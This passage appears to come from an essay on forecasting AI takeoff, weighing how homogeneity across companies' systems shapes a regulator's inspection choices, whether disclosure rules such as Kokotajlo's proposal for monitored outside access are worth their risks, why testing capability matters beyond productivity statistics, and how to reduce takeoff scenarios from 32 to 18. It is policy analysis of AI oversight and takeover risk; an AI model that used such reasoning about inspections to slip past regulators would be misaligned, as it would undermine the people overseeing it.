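Homogeneity can meet this requirement. Suppose that five companies and their AI systems are equally advanced, and a regulator can carry out either one thorough inspection, which finds any fault, or five quick ones, which detect only half of all types of fault. If the systems are copies, the thorough inspection finds any fault they share, while the quick ones have a 50 per cent chance of all missing it. If the systems have unrelated faults, the thorough inspection finds on average only a fifth of the faulty systems, while the quick ones find half. The regulator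 should therefore choose the thorough inspection for copies and the quick ones for unrelated systems, even though continuity, speed and locality are the same in both cases.

Visibility affects whether the benefits of disclosure rules outweigh their risks. Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's AI reaches an agreed level, the company should publish its best internal results and its argument that the public is safe. He would also have it give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. If takeoff would otherwise be hidden, the rules may be worth that risk. If developers need millions of customers to make progress, outsiders will see much of that progress anyway, and the rules would achieve less.

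Whether a government measures takeoff by capability or by impact affects which evidence it should watch. Productivity statistics may be enough for planning unemployment benefits, but they could remain normal while a company's internal AI became capable of a devastating cyberattack. To prepare for that, officials would need to test the AI itself.

A forecaster doesn't have to consider every dimension in every scenario. If a takeoff lasts a few hours, legislators can't respond during it however much they know. If one project is far ahead, it matters much less whether the other companies' systems resemble one another. If a forecaster asks about visibility only when takeoff is slow, and about similarity between companies only when several are about equally advanced, there is one scenario for a fast, local takeoff, two for a fast, multipolar one, two for a slow, local one, and four for a slow,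 multipolar one. Progress could be continuous or discontinuous in each of these nine, which makes 18 scenarios instead of 32.
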